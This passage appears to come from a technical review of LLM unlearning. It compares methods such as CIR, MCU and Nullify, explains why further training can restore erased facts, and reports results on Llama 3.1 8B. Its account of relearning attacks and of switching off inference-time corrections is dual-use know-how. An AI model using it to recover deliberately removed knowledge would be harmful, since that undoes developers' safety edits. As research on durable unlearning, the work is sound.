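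The same applies to edits of a model's internal vectors. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) proposes a penalty that keeps the edit's output away from the main directions of retained text. *Nullify* (2026) leaves the parameters unchanged and, while the model runs, corrects the internal vectors in directions that retained knowledge doesn't use. By design, the correction doesn't affect retained queries, so a user who asks about Camila's husband gets the original model's answer. The tie also stays in the parameters, and anyone with a copy of the model could switch off the correction.

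The more a model's representations overlap, the less such edits can erase without damaging other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models at the same level of forgetting. With two of three methods, the models that best separated forgotten from retained material lost about a quarter as much retained knowledge as the most entangled model. With the third method, the loss was 1.3 times smaller. The separation came from changes in training that may have had other effects too. Cleaner separation would help a developer delete one fact, but it would also better preserve the related facts from which the model could reconstruct it.

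### Common directions come back first

Confining an edit to unusual directions may also make it last. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, calculated the parameter change that would make a model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris". The same change weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, because the model's internal vectors for the two sentences are mostly the same. Further training on any capital city could restore what the sentences share, and with it the fact about Paris.

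Their method, CIR, finds the directions that many training texts have in common and removes them before calculating each change to the model. In 50 test runs, forgetting before the loss on retained text rose by 0.1% generally survived later training, while forgetting after that point was usually reversible. Deeb and Roger allowed up to 5% damage, which may be why so many of the facts they tried to remove came back.

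Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain the pattern with a simplified model of training. The share of an edit that relearning reverses in a given direction is about

1 − e^(−cσ²T),

where σ² is how much the internal vectors vary in that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3, relearning reverses 95% of the edit. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%. KAU relies on the same principle in knowledge graphs, since it favours directions that the next update will barely change.

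Ordinary unlearning mostly moves the vectors in the high-variance directions. Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU, removes those directions before calculating the unlearning loss. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure, which further trains the model on other facts from the same data set. "MLP breaking" is a loss that disrupts the outputs of the layers thought to store most facts.

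| Method | Dates of events: unlearned, retrained further | Computer security: unlearned, retrained further |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0%, 64.3% | 28.7%, 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 30.8%, 54.9% | 28.8%, 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7%, 37.4% | 28.0%, 50.5% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7%, 33.7% | 31.7%, 43.3% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 32.7%, 39.4% | 20.2%, 37.2% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9%, 30.9% | 25.9%, 31.6% |

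The original model scored 68.4% on the dates and 57.6% on computer security. MCU alone helped little on computer security, but the combination in the last row stayed within seven points of guessing on both data sets. It also kept the model's score on academic subjects within about a point of the original. These results are some of the strongest evidence that an edit can remove most of the hidden trace that such training would reveal.

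Deeb and Roger chose facts that reveal little about one another, so this result is not evidence against re-derivation. CIR and MCU are also precise enough to spare supporting facts that a cruder edit might accidentally damage.

A developer could use the same precision to block the inference by moving Camila's marriage from the retain set to the forget set. Every rewording of that fact would have to move too, including the statement that Xavier's wife is Camila. Any rewording left in the retain set would have gradients similar to those of the deleted wording, so by protecting it, GU would also partly protect the marriage.
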